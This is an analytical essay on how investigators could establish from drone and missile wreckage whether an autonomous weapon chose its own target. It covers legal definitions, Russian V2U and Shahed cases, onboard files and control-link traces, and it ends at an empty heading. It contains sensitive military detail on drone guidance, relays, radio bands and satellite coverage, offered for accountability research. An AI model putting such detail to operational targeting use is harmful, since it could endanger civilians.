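# From target-recognition hardware to proof that a weapon chose its own target

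## What has to be shown: that a weapon could choose a target, and that it did

Once a person has switched it on, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The law professor Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that has tracked and fired on incoming missiles by itself since 1980. Machines can now recognise a wider range of targets. Small drones carry a camera and a companion computer, which runs image recognition alongside the flight controller. These drones can pick out a truck or a person, whereas older systems looked for a missile or a radar beam.

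When one of these drones crashes or explodes, people usually collect the wreckage, which often includes the computer. The computer alone cannot establish that an autonomous weapon carried out the attack, though one may have. Armies are building autonomous functions into more and more of their equipment, and according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

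### Able to, set to, did

Three different propositions tend to get run together here:

1. The weapon was able to select a target. It carried the sensors, computer and software to decide that this particular object or person was to be attacked.
2. It was set to do so on this flight. Whoever launched it had left that function switched on and had not required a person to confirm the attack.
3. It did so in this engagement, that is, in this one attack on this one target.

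If a weapon selected its own target, it must have been able and set to do so, but ability and settings alone do not prove that it did. A weapon is autonomy-capable if only the ability has been shown. An autonomous engagement is an attack in which the weapon chose the target, with no further human decision after activation.

Anduril's Altius drones show that a weapon able to choose targets may not be set to do so. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that the Altius can carry out the whole mission by itself, and that the company has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can step in. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter arrangement, in which the operator decides whether the drone attacks a possible target it has found. An investigator who examined the software of a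 crashed Altius might well conclude, correctly, that the drone could choose targets, even though, on the chief executive's account, it had not chosen any.

The use of autonomous mode also does not prove that the weapon chose the target. Suppose an operator sends a drone to hunt for trucks on its own but keeps watching the video, spots a truck before the software detects it and marks it by hand. The operator chose that target. If the operator instead watches the drone pick a truck and lets it go ahead despite being able to call it off, the weapon chose the target. The operator has still made a decision, quite possibly a blameworthy one, by not stopping it.

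### What the definitions describe

Much of the debate borrows its terms from the US Department of Defense. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them.

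The word "can" in the definition refers to what the machine is able to do, but the rest refers to an occasion on which somebody activates the weapon and nobody intervenes afterwards. The US Congressional Research Service explains that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A semi-autonomous weapon, for example, is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A change of orders can therefore move a drone from one category to the other. Tan writes that some weapons able to act entirely alone are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

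The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, focuses on the act of selecting and attacking a target. Its August 2021 statement, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that after activation these weapons select targets and apply force because something in their surroundings matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user "does not choose the specific target, nor the precise time or place" of the attack. The ICRC's 2026 definition, as Sari quotes it, covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, with no "can" before the verbs. Applying it to a particular strike requires knowing what happened during that strike.

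The United Nations wording focuses mainly on what the machine can do. On 4 September 2026, the expert group where governments discuss these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report by consensus. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) sets out the report's central formula. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technology that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and without intervention by a human operating it. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft paragraph "workable and principled".

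Before the adoption, the Chair read out the group's understanding of the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that neither the purpose of a weapon's design nor its primary function counts. If that is right, an autonomy-capable drone apparently falls within paragraph 25 even on a flight where a pilot picked the target. Tan instead thinks a weapon becomes autonomous partly through the choice to let it act alone.

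The claim "They used a lethal autonomous weapon system" could be true of an attack in the sense of paragraph 25 even if a person chose the target. Readers therefore need to know which sense the speaker meant.

The paragraph is also not settled law. The Chair called it a working characterisation, and its wording could change again. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the treaty's Review Conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether that instrument will be binding.

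### One drone, one truck

In the simplest attack, one drone hits one truck on a country road. Such an attack has three competing explanations.

Under machine selection, the weapon itself chooses the target. For example, a soldier launches a drone towards a stretch of road with instructions to attack military trucks. Ten minutes later the camera picks up three vehicles, the software rates two as probable trucks, and the drone dives on the nearer one. Nobody on the launching side had seen that truck before the launch. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that flies over an area, waits, and dives on a target), selects radars in a similar way. According to Sari in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the Harpy can fly into an area without prior intelligence on where the radars are, compare the signals it detects with a stored library, and attack a match.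 It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

With operator lock-on, a person chooses the target. The operator flies the same drone down the same road, sees the truck on the video feed, draws a box round it and confirms. Jamming then cuts the control link a few hundred metres from the target, and the software keeps the truck in the centre of the picture until impact. Although a person chose the truck, this automatic last stretch, called terminal guidance, can look very much like autonomy from the outside, because nobody could have intervened in those final seconds. Tan reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked roughly this way, with operators handing over control only for the final dive.

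Under fixed aim, a person chooses the target even earlier, before launch. For example, a reconnaissance photograph shows a truck parked beside a barn, and a soldier enters its exact position. The drone flies there and hits whatever is on that spot. Its software does a lot of processing on the way, perhaps matching the ground below against stored images if satellite navigation is jammed, but only to navigate.

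The three accounts would lead to different outcomes if the truck drove off before the strike. Under machine selection the drone would look for another truck, under operator lock-on it would try to follow the marked truck, and under fixed aim it would hit the ground beside the barn. In the example, though, the truck stayed where it was, and all three flights ended with a burnt truck surrounded by the same motors, camera and computer. Even the recognition software can be the same, because a drone with several modes carries all of them on every flight, and a model trained to find trucks stays in memory whether or not it was used.

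In a 2021 article that Rešlová also reprints, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like" one used by hand. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter at the centre of a claim about Libya.

### Choosing a target or choosing where to hit it

The three accounts assume that one can tell when a target has been chosen, but often one can't without an argument. If a person names a site and the software picks the object within it, the weapon may have selected a target, or it may only have chosen an aim point, the exact spot on a target that the person had already selected.

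Sari's working paper describes two ways to read "selecting a target." On the wide reading, it includes both a person's choice of a category ("enemy vehicles") and the machine's discovery of an actual vehicle, so selection is never wholly automatic. On the narrow reading, it means only finding the particular vehicle. Selection can then be wholly automatic, but only because the definition leaves out what the person did. Sari himself treats selection as a process. In NATO's targeting procedure, a pool of candidates shrinks step by step, from political guidance on what may be attacked at all, through intelligence work and legal checks, to a last confirmation that the thing in view is the intended target. He would therefore ask which steps people performed before activation and which they left to the machine.

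That seems right, but we can still draw a line. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives, and Sari argues that this duty applies to each specific object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't tell you whether the shape in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. A person or a machine has to decide that for each object, and whichever does so has made the choice that matters here.

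The UN text takes roughly the same position. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's running draft, did not exclude a weapon from the definition just because an operator had set the target's parameters. The adopted version also mentions a "specific group of targets". The Chair explained that this means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. He contrasted it with a category within which the system itself selects which objects to attack. A weapon that does this stays within the definition.

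If a person designates one warehouse and the software steers for the loading door, the software has chosen an aim point. If a person draws a box around a village and the software searches it for trucks, the weapon has selected the target, even though a person chose the village. A case between these two is harder to classify. An officer knows from reconnaissance that twelve army trucks are in a yard, wants any of them destroyed, and sends a drone that picks one. Under the American and UN wording, the trucks appear to be a specific group that people had determined, so the drone's choice would not count as machine selection.

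A thirteenth truck might have driven into the yard after launch. If the software would have treated it like the other twelve, the officer had in effect chosen a place and a type of object, and the weapon was free to attack something no person had looked at. Tan raises a similar problem with a formation of tanks. Aerial reconnaissance spots it, a brigade launches a swarm twenty minutes later, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the American directive does not specify how tightly bounded a group must be.

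To select, in the ordinary meaning that Sari starts from, is to prefer some candidates over others by applying criteria. Recognition software that scores several trucks in a yard and attacks one is doing that. An artillery shell fired into the same yard is not, because it doesn't compare alternatives, even though the officer who fired it didn't choose which truck it would hit either. The case for selection is weaker where the site is itself a single object. A petrol station, like the one at the centre of a claim from Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, is one installation that a person can designate, but it also contains pumps, tanks and vehicles. Whether the software chose a target there depends on what the person had designated, which can't be determined from a crater in the forecourt.

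### Why it matters who chose

The rules under discussion mostly would not ban autonomous weapons as objects, the way blinding lasers are banned, so finding one in the rubble would be much weaker evidence of a violation. The ICRC did propose in 2021 to prohibit weapons "designed or used" to attack people directly, which would cover the weapon itself as well as its use. But the text that the expert group adopted in September 2026 no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The prohibition the ICRC singled out for support in the July draft was a prohibition on use. Whether someone has broken a rule on human control in this form depends on how they used the weapon on a particular occasion.

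The same machine can also be used lawfully in one setting and unlawfully in another. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that loiters over an area and attacks armoured vehicles. It recognises them 99 percent of the time but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Over a town by day, it seems to pose an unacceptable risk to children. Using it at night, with orders to stay at least 500 feet from any school, may be lawful because buses are then mostly empty and parked at the schools. The drone differs only in its instructions, so an investigator who recovered only the recognition model would find the same error rate in both cases.

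So a finding about an attack needs evidence of the instructions the weapon was given and of what it did with them. The June 2026 draft of the UN text would have helped a little, since it required the functions that select and engage targets to be adequately traceable. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version drops the word "traceable", which removes the most obvious basis for requiring armies to record how a weapon selected its target.

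## What hardware and software found in debris can and cannot show

If an army keeps no record of how a weapon selected its target, or won't share it, investigators have to start from the wreckage. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues for using drone wreckage from Ukraine, because both sides lose drones in huge numbers and a recovered drone may still hold flight logs, altitude data, images and video. He also warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

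The best-preserved wrecks are an unrepresentative sample. A drone that hits its target usually explodes, and its electronics sit close to the warhead. If air defences bring a drone down, its computer may survive, but the drone hit nothing, so there may be no engagement to explain. Analysts therefore learn much about these weapons from failed flights and apply it to successful attacks by other drones of the same type. This is reasonable only if the drones were alike, and drones of the same type sometimes differ.

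### One camera and one computer

Many small drones have two computers. The flight controller keeps the aircraft stable and drives the motors, while the companion computer processes video. In the Russian wrecks discussed here, the companion computer is a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and drones. Its graphics processor does many calculations at once, which suits neural networks and most other image processing. A German shop sells one version, the Orin NX, for €685, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*.

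Software can use this computer in at least three ways, of which image recognition is the most discussed. A trained model takes each video frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. The program discards boxes that score too low.

Visual navigation uses the same frames to find the drone's position. The program matches road junctions, field edges and roofs in the frames to a stored picture of the ground whose coordinates are known. It can do this without being able to recognize a truck.

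For terminal guidance, the program starts with a small patch of the picture that someone or something has marked. It finds the most similar patch in the next frame, measures how far that patch is from the centre, and steers to bring it back to the centre. It can do this without identifying what the patch shows.

All three functions need a camera, a processor and a connection to the flight controller. One drone can have all of them, as Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor apparently does. Censor.NET's *Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system* reports that, according to the ministry, the drone has daytime and thermal cameras, navigation without GPS, a remote control module, and automatic guidance in the final approach, when the pilot controls only the speed. The ministry also says that the guidance system "identifies the target", so even the weapon's own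 side leaves it unclear whether the pilot or the software chooses the target.

A camera alone can't show whether the weapon selected its own target, an operator locked it onto one, or it was aimed at a fixed point. The camera's position helps a little. One that points straight down was probably for navigation, and one in the nose gives the view that an operator or a recognition model would need. An infrared camera shows only that the drone had night vision.

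The computer is not much more informative. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many companies developing AI for defence, including Helsing and Skydio, use Jetson boards. Dronolab's *Jetson Orin Carrier Board* describes a student drone with a parts list similar to that of a Russian attack drone: an Orin NX, a storage drive, ports for cameras, a connection to the flight controller, and a 4G link for sending video and telemetry to the pilot.

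Censor.NET's *DIU has revealed specifications of Russian "Lancet" and "Scalpel" drones* reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that an operator controls both loitering munitions in real time. It also reports that Russian drones may carry Jetson modules and that the Lancet shows attempts at autonomous guidance. A Jetson found in the remains of a Lancet would therefore be consistent with an operator having locked on to the target.

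Counting such parts across many wrecks doesn't help much in establishing whether the drones chose their own targets. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, identified 705 "AI-relevant" components in Russian drones, but the count includes memory and sensors as well as processors, and almost any modern drone needs all three.

The wiring helps investigators narrow down what a Jetson could do. If it connects to the camera and the radio but not to the flight controller, it may compress video or draw boxes on an operator's screen, but it can't steer. If it does connect to the flight controller, it could select targets, navigate visually, or provide terminal guidance.

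### The V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, usually abbreviated HUR, published its findings on the V2U on 9 June 2025. The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with an electric propeller and a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists what the HUR and others found inside:

- a good camera and a Jetson Orin on a Chinese-made carrier board (the circuit board into which the module plugs);
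- a 128-gigabyte drive;
- a laser rangefinder that points downwards;
- satellite and inertial guidance;
- a router for the LTE mobile network, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider.

The HUR drew several conclusions from these parts, some stronger than others. It suggested that the drone navigates by comparing the camera picture with images loaded on the drive. That is a good inference, because such a system needs a camera and a large drive. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected several V2Us, thinks the rangefinder may help by matching the height of the ground. The HUR also thought the single GPS module probably meant the Russians had given up on satellite navigation. This inference is weaker, since a drone with one GPS module can still use it whenever nobody is jamming it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations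 Update June 11, 2025* (2025) presents this point as the HUR's assessment.

The most important claim here is that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Long War Journal, Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* and Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* all relay this claim or something close to it. They connect it to the Jetson and to recognition software, but none mentions a recovered model, class list or piece of targeting code. The HUR may have examined such files without publishing them, but there is less published evidence for the claim about selection than for the claim about navigation.

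Long War Journal and Defence Blog report that an operator can also pilot the V2U by video over the mobile network. So the drone that the HUR described in June 2025 could have carried out any of the three kinds of attack, because it had a computer that could run recognition software, a video channel for an operator, and a way to reach a preset point.

Sources disagree about the carrier board. Long War Journal and Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* call it a Leetop A603. Militarnyi, Defence Blog, the Institute for the Study of War and the news agency Interfax-Ukraine call it a Leetop A203. The A203 has better support because Interfax-Ukraine was relaying the HUR's statement directly, but the entry on the HUR's War&Sanctions portal or a legible photograph of the board should settle it. The board's model matters for deciding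 whether two wrecks are the same version of the drone, but not for deciding who chose a target, because the recognition software would run on the Nvidia module in either case.

V2U versions differ. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) ("Threat of the Future"), published after a V2U struck an industrial area of Kharkiv on 1 January 2026, describes the LTE modem from the June findings. It also quotes Beskrestnov's remark that newer drones had none, made in September 2025 when he had just examined a third V2U with no LTE modem. Neither description establishes what was on board the drone that hit Kharkiv. Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* reports that some V2Us are used for reconnaissance and for correcting artillery fire. A reconnaissance version might use the same recognition software only to report what it detects.

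A drone's capabilities can be mistaken for evidence that it chose its own target. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, where they had apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market and decided to attack. Long War Journal repeats the account on the assumption that the targets were civilian and that the drones identified them by themselves. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), presents the autonomous attack as fact in its headline and supports it by describing what the drone can do. With a mobile-network video link on board, a person watching the feed could also have chosen the market.

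### The Shahed numbered MS001

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian long-range attack drone that Russia also builds, under the name Geran-2. The ordinary version flies to coordinates entered before launch, so its aim is fixed. In June 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down an unusual one in the Sumy region, numbered MS001, that contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin.

Major General Vladyslav Klochkov of Ukraine made the strongest claim about the MS001, calling it "an autonomous combat platform that sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware. He said it identifies targets, selects the most valuable one and adapts when the target moves.

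The HUR was more careful in an analysis it gave to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media on 24 June. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that the HUR believed the Jetson enabled target recognition and autonomous terminal guidance, but had not confirmed that the drone used AI to change its route or evade air defences. The HUR published more detail a few days later. According to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera*, the module compares the camera picture with uploaded models "for re-aiming or target selection in automatic mode".

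The "or" in that sentence separates two different capabilities. Re-aiming means correcting the path towards a target that somebody has already chosen, which fits operator lock-on or fixed aim, while selecting a target automatically is machine selection. Other translations blur this difference. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) uses the phrase "targeting or selecting targets" and adds that Shaheds can now recognise and strike "predefined targets". A predefined target could be a type of object, such as a fuel tank, in which case the weapon would choose which one to strike, or it could be one particular building that a person had already chosen.

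The wreck also held equipment for an operator. Both UNN and Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance* list a radio modem and a subsystem for transmitting video, telemetry or group commands. Klochkov's parts list also includes the modem, though he assigns it to telemetry and communication within a swarm. He may be right, but the modem could probably also carry a person's commands, and nothing in his list rules that out.

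He also describes the drone's programmable chips as "onboard adaptive logic", but the HUR says the drone uses them for signal processing, as earlier versions used Chinese chips. Litnarovych takes a converter that turns the analogue camera signal into digital video as a sign of possible live transmission. It might be, but the Jetson also needs digital frames, so the converter is equally consistent with onboard recognition and with an operator watching from the ground.

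Beskrestnov published photographs on 19 June of what was probably a very similar aircraft, and may be the same wreck as MS001. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*, reports that it had a Jetson vision module and a radio modem that let an operator fly it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. A Telegram channel that analysed the wreck concluded that the vision module was for terminal guidance. The satellite antenna reportedly has eight elements in Beskrestnov's find and four in the HUR's, but the HUR also describes a receiver with eight channels, so somebody may have confused the two numbers.

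Whether there were one or two wrecks, the hardware described fits operator lock-on at least as well as it fits the "digital predator" of Klochkov's post. Russian documents about the Shahed-236, which the MS001 seems to match, also suggest operator lock-on. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses New Shahed With Thermal Imaging in Ukraine* describes a test that Iran staged for a Russian delegation. The drone flew to the area in the dark, an operator picked one of four containers during the flight, the seeker locked on, and the drone hit within three to five metres.

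The documents also give two ranges, 220 kilometres under operator control and over 1,000 in autonomous mode. "Autonomous" may mean only that the drone flies to preset coordinates by itself, as every ordinary Shahed does, so the longer range does not prove that it searches for targets when it is out of radio contact.

So Klochkov claimed too much. The MS001 was quite possibly able to select targets, and the HUR had reasons to suspect that it could, but the public evidence doesn't establish even that. It also isn't evidence of an autonomous engagement. Militarnyi reports that the wreck was found after a Russian night attack, but Ukrainian forces had shot the drone down, and no source reports that it hit a target.

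### The S-71M missile

There is even less evidence on the S-71M Monochrome, a Russian air-launched cruise missile. On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (HUR) reported a Jetson Orin module in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) and wrote that its use "may indicate" that the missile employs artificial intelligence. It did not say what the module does. A cruise missile could use it for visual navigation, terminal guidance, target recognition, or some mixture of these.

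The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), strengthens the claim by saying that the module "strongly implies" AI use. That reading has some basis, since people buy Jetson modules mostly to process images. But visual navigation would also count as AI use under many definitions, and it doesn't involve selecting a target.

The HUR's announcement covered several weapons, and its list of "other components identified" includes a Chinese Honpho camera from the Geran-4 drone, parts of a passive radar seeker from the Geran-2, and parts of the seeker from the Kinzhal ballistic missile. Dovhaniuk, in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, mistakenly reported all of them as parts of the S-71M. Tom's Hardware also reported that the camera was in the S-71M, and suggested that the Jetson could use it to recognise images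 in real time and assist terminal guidance.

If a press summary wrongly attributes another weapon's camera to the S-71M, the missile seems to have a complete vision system, when the HUR announcement establishes only that it has a computer. The S-71M probably does have some kind of camera, since the Jetson would be of little use without one, but this is a guess, and the HUR did not report one. An investigator who relies on a press summary should check which weapon each part came from.

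Tom's Hardware also reports that markings on the chip date its packaging to March 2025. The module therefore reached Russia well after Western export restrictions began, which is useful evidence about sanctions but not about how the missile finds its target.

### When there is no AI chip

So finding a Jetson proves little about who chose the target. Kallenborn agrees that a chip specially designed for AI is not conclusive evidence of an autonomous weapon, but he considers the lack of one "strong evidence" that a drone can't act autonomously. If he is right, investigators could quickly rule out autonomy in a large share of wrecks.

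The lack of a neural-network chip does not show that a weapon was incapable of autonomy if the weapon doesn't use a camera to find its targets. The Harpy and the Phalanx naval gun, for example, are both generally considered capable of autonomy. The Harpy matches radar signals against a stored library. Each signal can be described by a few measurements, such as its frequency and the spacing of its pulses, so an ordinary processor can do the comparison. Phalanx was picking out missiles long before anyone sold neural-network chips.

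A pressure mine needs no computer, yet no person decides which soldier or farmer it will hurt. The mine probably doesn't "select" anyone in the ordinary sense of comparing candidates. Some sea mines come closer, because they respond only to ships with a certain magnetic or acoustic signature. An investigator who searched the fragments of either kind for an AI chip would find none, and its absence would not show whether a person had chosen the victim.

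The HUR reported in August 2026 that Russia has begun to fit Geran-2 drones with passive radar seekers, to detect and attack air defence systems and radar stations. Such a drone might fly to an area and attack whichever radar switches on, or it might home in on one radar whose position a person had entered beforehand. A wreck with this seeker and no Jetson would be consistent with either possibility, and Kallenborn's rule would wrongly exclude the first.

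Even a weapon that recognises targets by camera may not need a specialised AI chip. Small recognition models run on ordinary processors, though slowly and less accurately, and a drone that looks for one hot object against a cold field may need hardly any computing. Kallenborn himself notes in the same essay that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, and that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. It is also hard to say which chips count as AI chips. The programmable chips in the MS001 could in principle run a neural network, although the HUR reported that they process signals.

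Finally, investigators may not find a chip that the weapon carried, because the chip burnt or a soldier took it before they arrived. Recognition software could also run on the ground, on video that the drone sends back, so a machine might choose the target even if the drone carries no suitable computer.

A narrower version of the claim holds. If investigators recover nearly all of a small drone, its only sensor for finding targets is a camera, and no processor on board could analyse the video, then the drone almost certainly did not recognise a truck by itself. Kallenborn probably had such drones in mind, and his rule is a good one for them. The safe procedure is to identify the sensor first, then ask whether the electronics could have picked a target from its signal.

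### What the files show

Files on a recovered drive can show much more than the hardware, but some are much better evidence than others. Stored terrain images are the weakest evidence, followed by a general recognition model, then a model trained for military targets together with its list of classes. Code that passes a detection to the steering is the strongest.

Stored terrain images show that the drone could probably navigate without satellites. It would need to do that whether an operator was flying it, it was heading for a fixed target, or it was searching for a target itself, so the images hardly distinguish between these accounts. The area they cover may help a little more. A narrow strip of images ending at one building suggests that somebody planned a flight to that building, and a stored close-up of the building would be better evidence of a fixed target. Images of a whole district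 would suit a search, but also an operator who wanted to fly freely around it.

A recognition model is a file of numbers that a neural network has learned in training. Investigators can load it on their own computer and see how it labels photographs, so it is much more useful to them than the chip it ran on. It establishes that the drone could label objects. That is consistent with machine selection, but also with operator lock-on, where the software may draw boxes on the screen for a person to choose from, or find a truck the operator has marked after it passes behind trees. It is also consistent with fixed aim, where the software might pick out the door of a building that a person had chosen.

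The model's origin also matters. Developers often start from a public model trained on everyday photographs. One widely used collection, COCO, has 80 classes, including people, trucks and toothbrushes. If investigators find an unaltered model of this kind, its "person" class is no sign that anybody meant the drone to attack people. But to train a model that distinguishes types of howitzer in infrared pictures, somebody must have collected those pictures for a military purpose.

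The list of classes names the model's outputs, so that class 3, for example, means "fuel truck". It shows what the developers wanted the software to tell apart, which may include things that aren't targets. A developer might include ambulances so that the drone avoids them, or bridges because they are good landmarks. According to The Insider, citing the New York Times, researchers who examined a Jetson module from Russian drone wreckage found unencrypted terrain images and code showing which categories the system had learned to "recognize and attack". A class list can support the claim that the system recognizes those categories, but showing that it attacks them also requires code that treats them as targets.

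The code between recognition and steering is the best thing to find, because it can show whether an operator or the recognition model supplied the box that terminal guidance follows. The tracker may wait for a message from the operator giving the box's position, or it may take the detection with the highest score. The code after that point, including the tracking, the steering and the dive, may be identical line for line in both cases. An investigator should therefore start at the steering command and work backwards until they find either an operator's input or the recognition model.

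The same program will often allow attacks both with and without a person's confirmation. It might require confirmation while the control link works and drop the requirement ten seconds after the link is lost, or it might have a setting that turns confirmation off. The settings file from the flight is therefore almost as important as the code, because it can show whether the weapon was set to select a target as well as able to do so. Investigators also have to check that the code was in use. Developers leave old versions and test scripts on their machines, and a function that turns a detection into a dive proves little if no other part of the program ever calls it.

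Suppose that none of these doubts applies. The code was live, the settings allowed it to act alone, and it made the drone dive on any truck that scored above a threshold, with no operator input. No other software find is as strong, and it would clearly justify calling the drone autonomy-capable. It still wouldn't prove that the software chose the target in a particular strike. The same program may tell the drone to dive on a preset point if it finds nothing before the battery runs low. If smoke hid the road, no detection reached the threshold, and the drone fell on coordinates where a truck happened to be parked, then a person had chosen the spot before launch. The files would be the same in either case, except for any record that the program wrote while it was running.

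## Testing whether a person could have been connected

Files from a wreck often don't show who chose the target, but an investigator can still ask whether anyone could have chosen it during the flight. To lock a drone on to a truck, an operator needs a control link that carries the drone's picture to them and their commands back. If no link was working while the truck was in view, operator lock-on is very unlikely. Machine selection and fixed aim both remain possible, because neither needs a link.

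The check has four steps:

1. List every channel that this weapon could have carried, including those in earlier wrecks of the same type.
2. Search the wreck, and the ground the drone flew over, for parts of each one.
3. Ask for records that other people hold, such as radio monitors, phone companies and jamming crews.
4. If the link failed, work out when, and whether the operator could have seen the target by then.

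One surviving part can show that a drone had a link, but showing that it had none is much harder because the investigator has to exclude every channel.

### Five channels and the traces they leave

Many small attack drones have an ordinary radio link. Centrum.cz's *Nejmodernější rušičky za miliony jsou k ničemu*, a Czech article about jamming, lists the usual bands as 868 MHz, 915 MHz or 2.4 GHz for commands to the drone and 5.8 GHz for the video it sends back. Crews change bands to escape jamming, so a drone may use others. The wreck may contain a receiver (often smaller than a postage stamp), a video transmitter and some antennas. A simple antenna is about a quarter of a wavelength long, roughly 8 centimetres at 900 MHz and a little over 1 centimetre at 5.8 GHz, so even a loose one gives a clue to the band.

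A drone on the mobile network carries a modem and a SIM card, as the V2U did in June 2025. The phone company may have records of whether that SIM was connected at the time of the attack and how much data it sent. Live video uses far more data than an occasional position report, so those records could help show whether the drone was sending video that a person could have watched, which the modem alone does not show.

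A satellite terminal is a flat antenna with its own electronics. Finding one suggests that somebody wanted the drone to have a link, but the link may not have worked. In early 2026 SpaceX began accepting only registered Starlink terminals in Ukraine, and according to Fakti.bg's *Satellite War* this cut off the ones Russian forces were using. A Starlink terminal in a Russian drone from later in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that anyone was connected.

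Russia's Rassvet network had 32 satellites by November 2026. The HUR says they cover Ukraine only intermittently (The Straits Times, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*, 2026). The security expert Mykola Zientsev counts at least two good windows a day, each longer than an hour (UNN, *Russia is already using its Starlink equivalent, "Rassvet," over Ukraine*, 2026). Beskrestnov describes periods of 30 to 40 minutes (UA.News, *Flash Warned of a Threat to Russia's "Rassvet" Satellite System*). Orbits are predictable, so an investigator who knows the place and minute of an attack can calculate whether a satellite was overhead. On either estimate the network would have been out of reach for most of the day, though that will change as Russia launches more satellites.

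Relays are harder to exclude because the attack drone carries an ordinary modem, and the device that passes its signal on is not in the wreck. Russian forces reportedly send out two reconnaissance drones with one attack drone and use the middle one as a relay, which extends the reach to up to 300 kilometres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). With mesh modems, every drone in a group can be a relay, and the data takes another route if one drone drops out.

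A relay can also sit on the ground. In October 2026, Beskrestnov suggested that Russia might be steering Shaheds through relays hidden in Kyiv. NV's *Flash shows Mesh modems that could be used to build repeaters* (2026) reports that he then showed modems small enough to hide in a car or suitcase, which would need only power and an internet connection. The article does not mention anyone finding such a relay in the city, but the possibility weakens any argument that a drone was too far from Russian lines for a person to be flying it. According to Litnarovych, Beskrestnov also thought that relays in the air could extend the 150-kilometre range of the radio in the June 2025 Shahed.

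The last channel is an optical fibre, a glass thread that unwinds behind the drone and carries video and commands as light. The wreck may contain a reel and a small converter that turns the light into electrical signals, and the thread lies across the ground. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, writes that drones have littered vast areas of Ukrainian farmland and forest with fibre. A thread near a crater may therefore belong to another drone, so the investigator should try to follow it to the reel.

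An explosion can destroy all of these parts. On a small quadcopter, the receiver weighs about a gram and may sit a few centimetres from the warhead. Fire can melt a plastic reel, and after a long flight there may be little thread left on it. Parts are more likely to survive in the tail of a winged drone that has its warhead in the nose.

Investigators should record how much of the drone they recovered. If they have only one motor and half a wing, not finding a receiver is almost no evidence that the drone lacked one. They can also look for indirect traces of a receiver, such as a torn cable in a socket or an empty bracket. The flight controller's settings may assign one of its ports to a receiver, which is good evidence that the drone had one even if nobody finds it.

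### Listening for the drone

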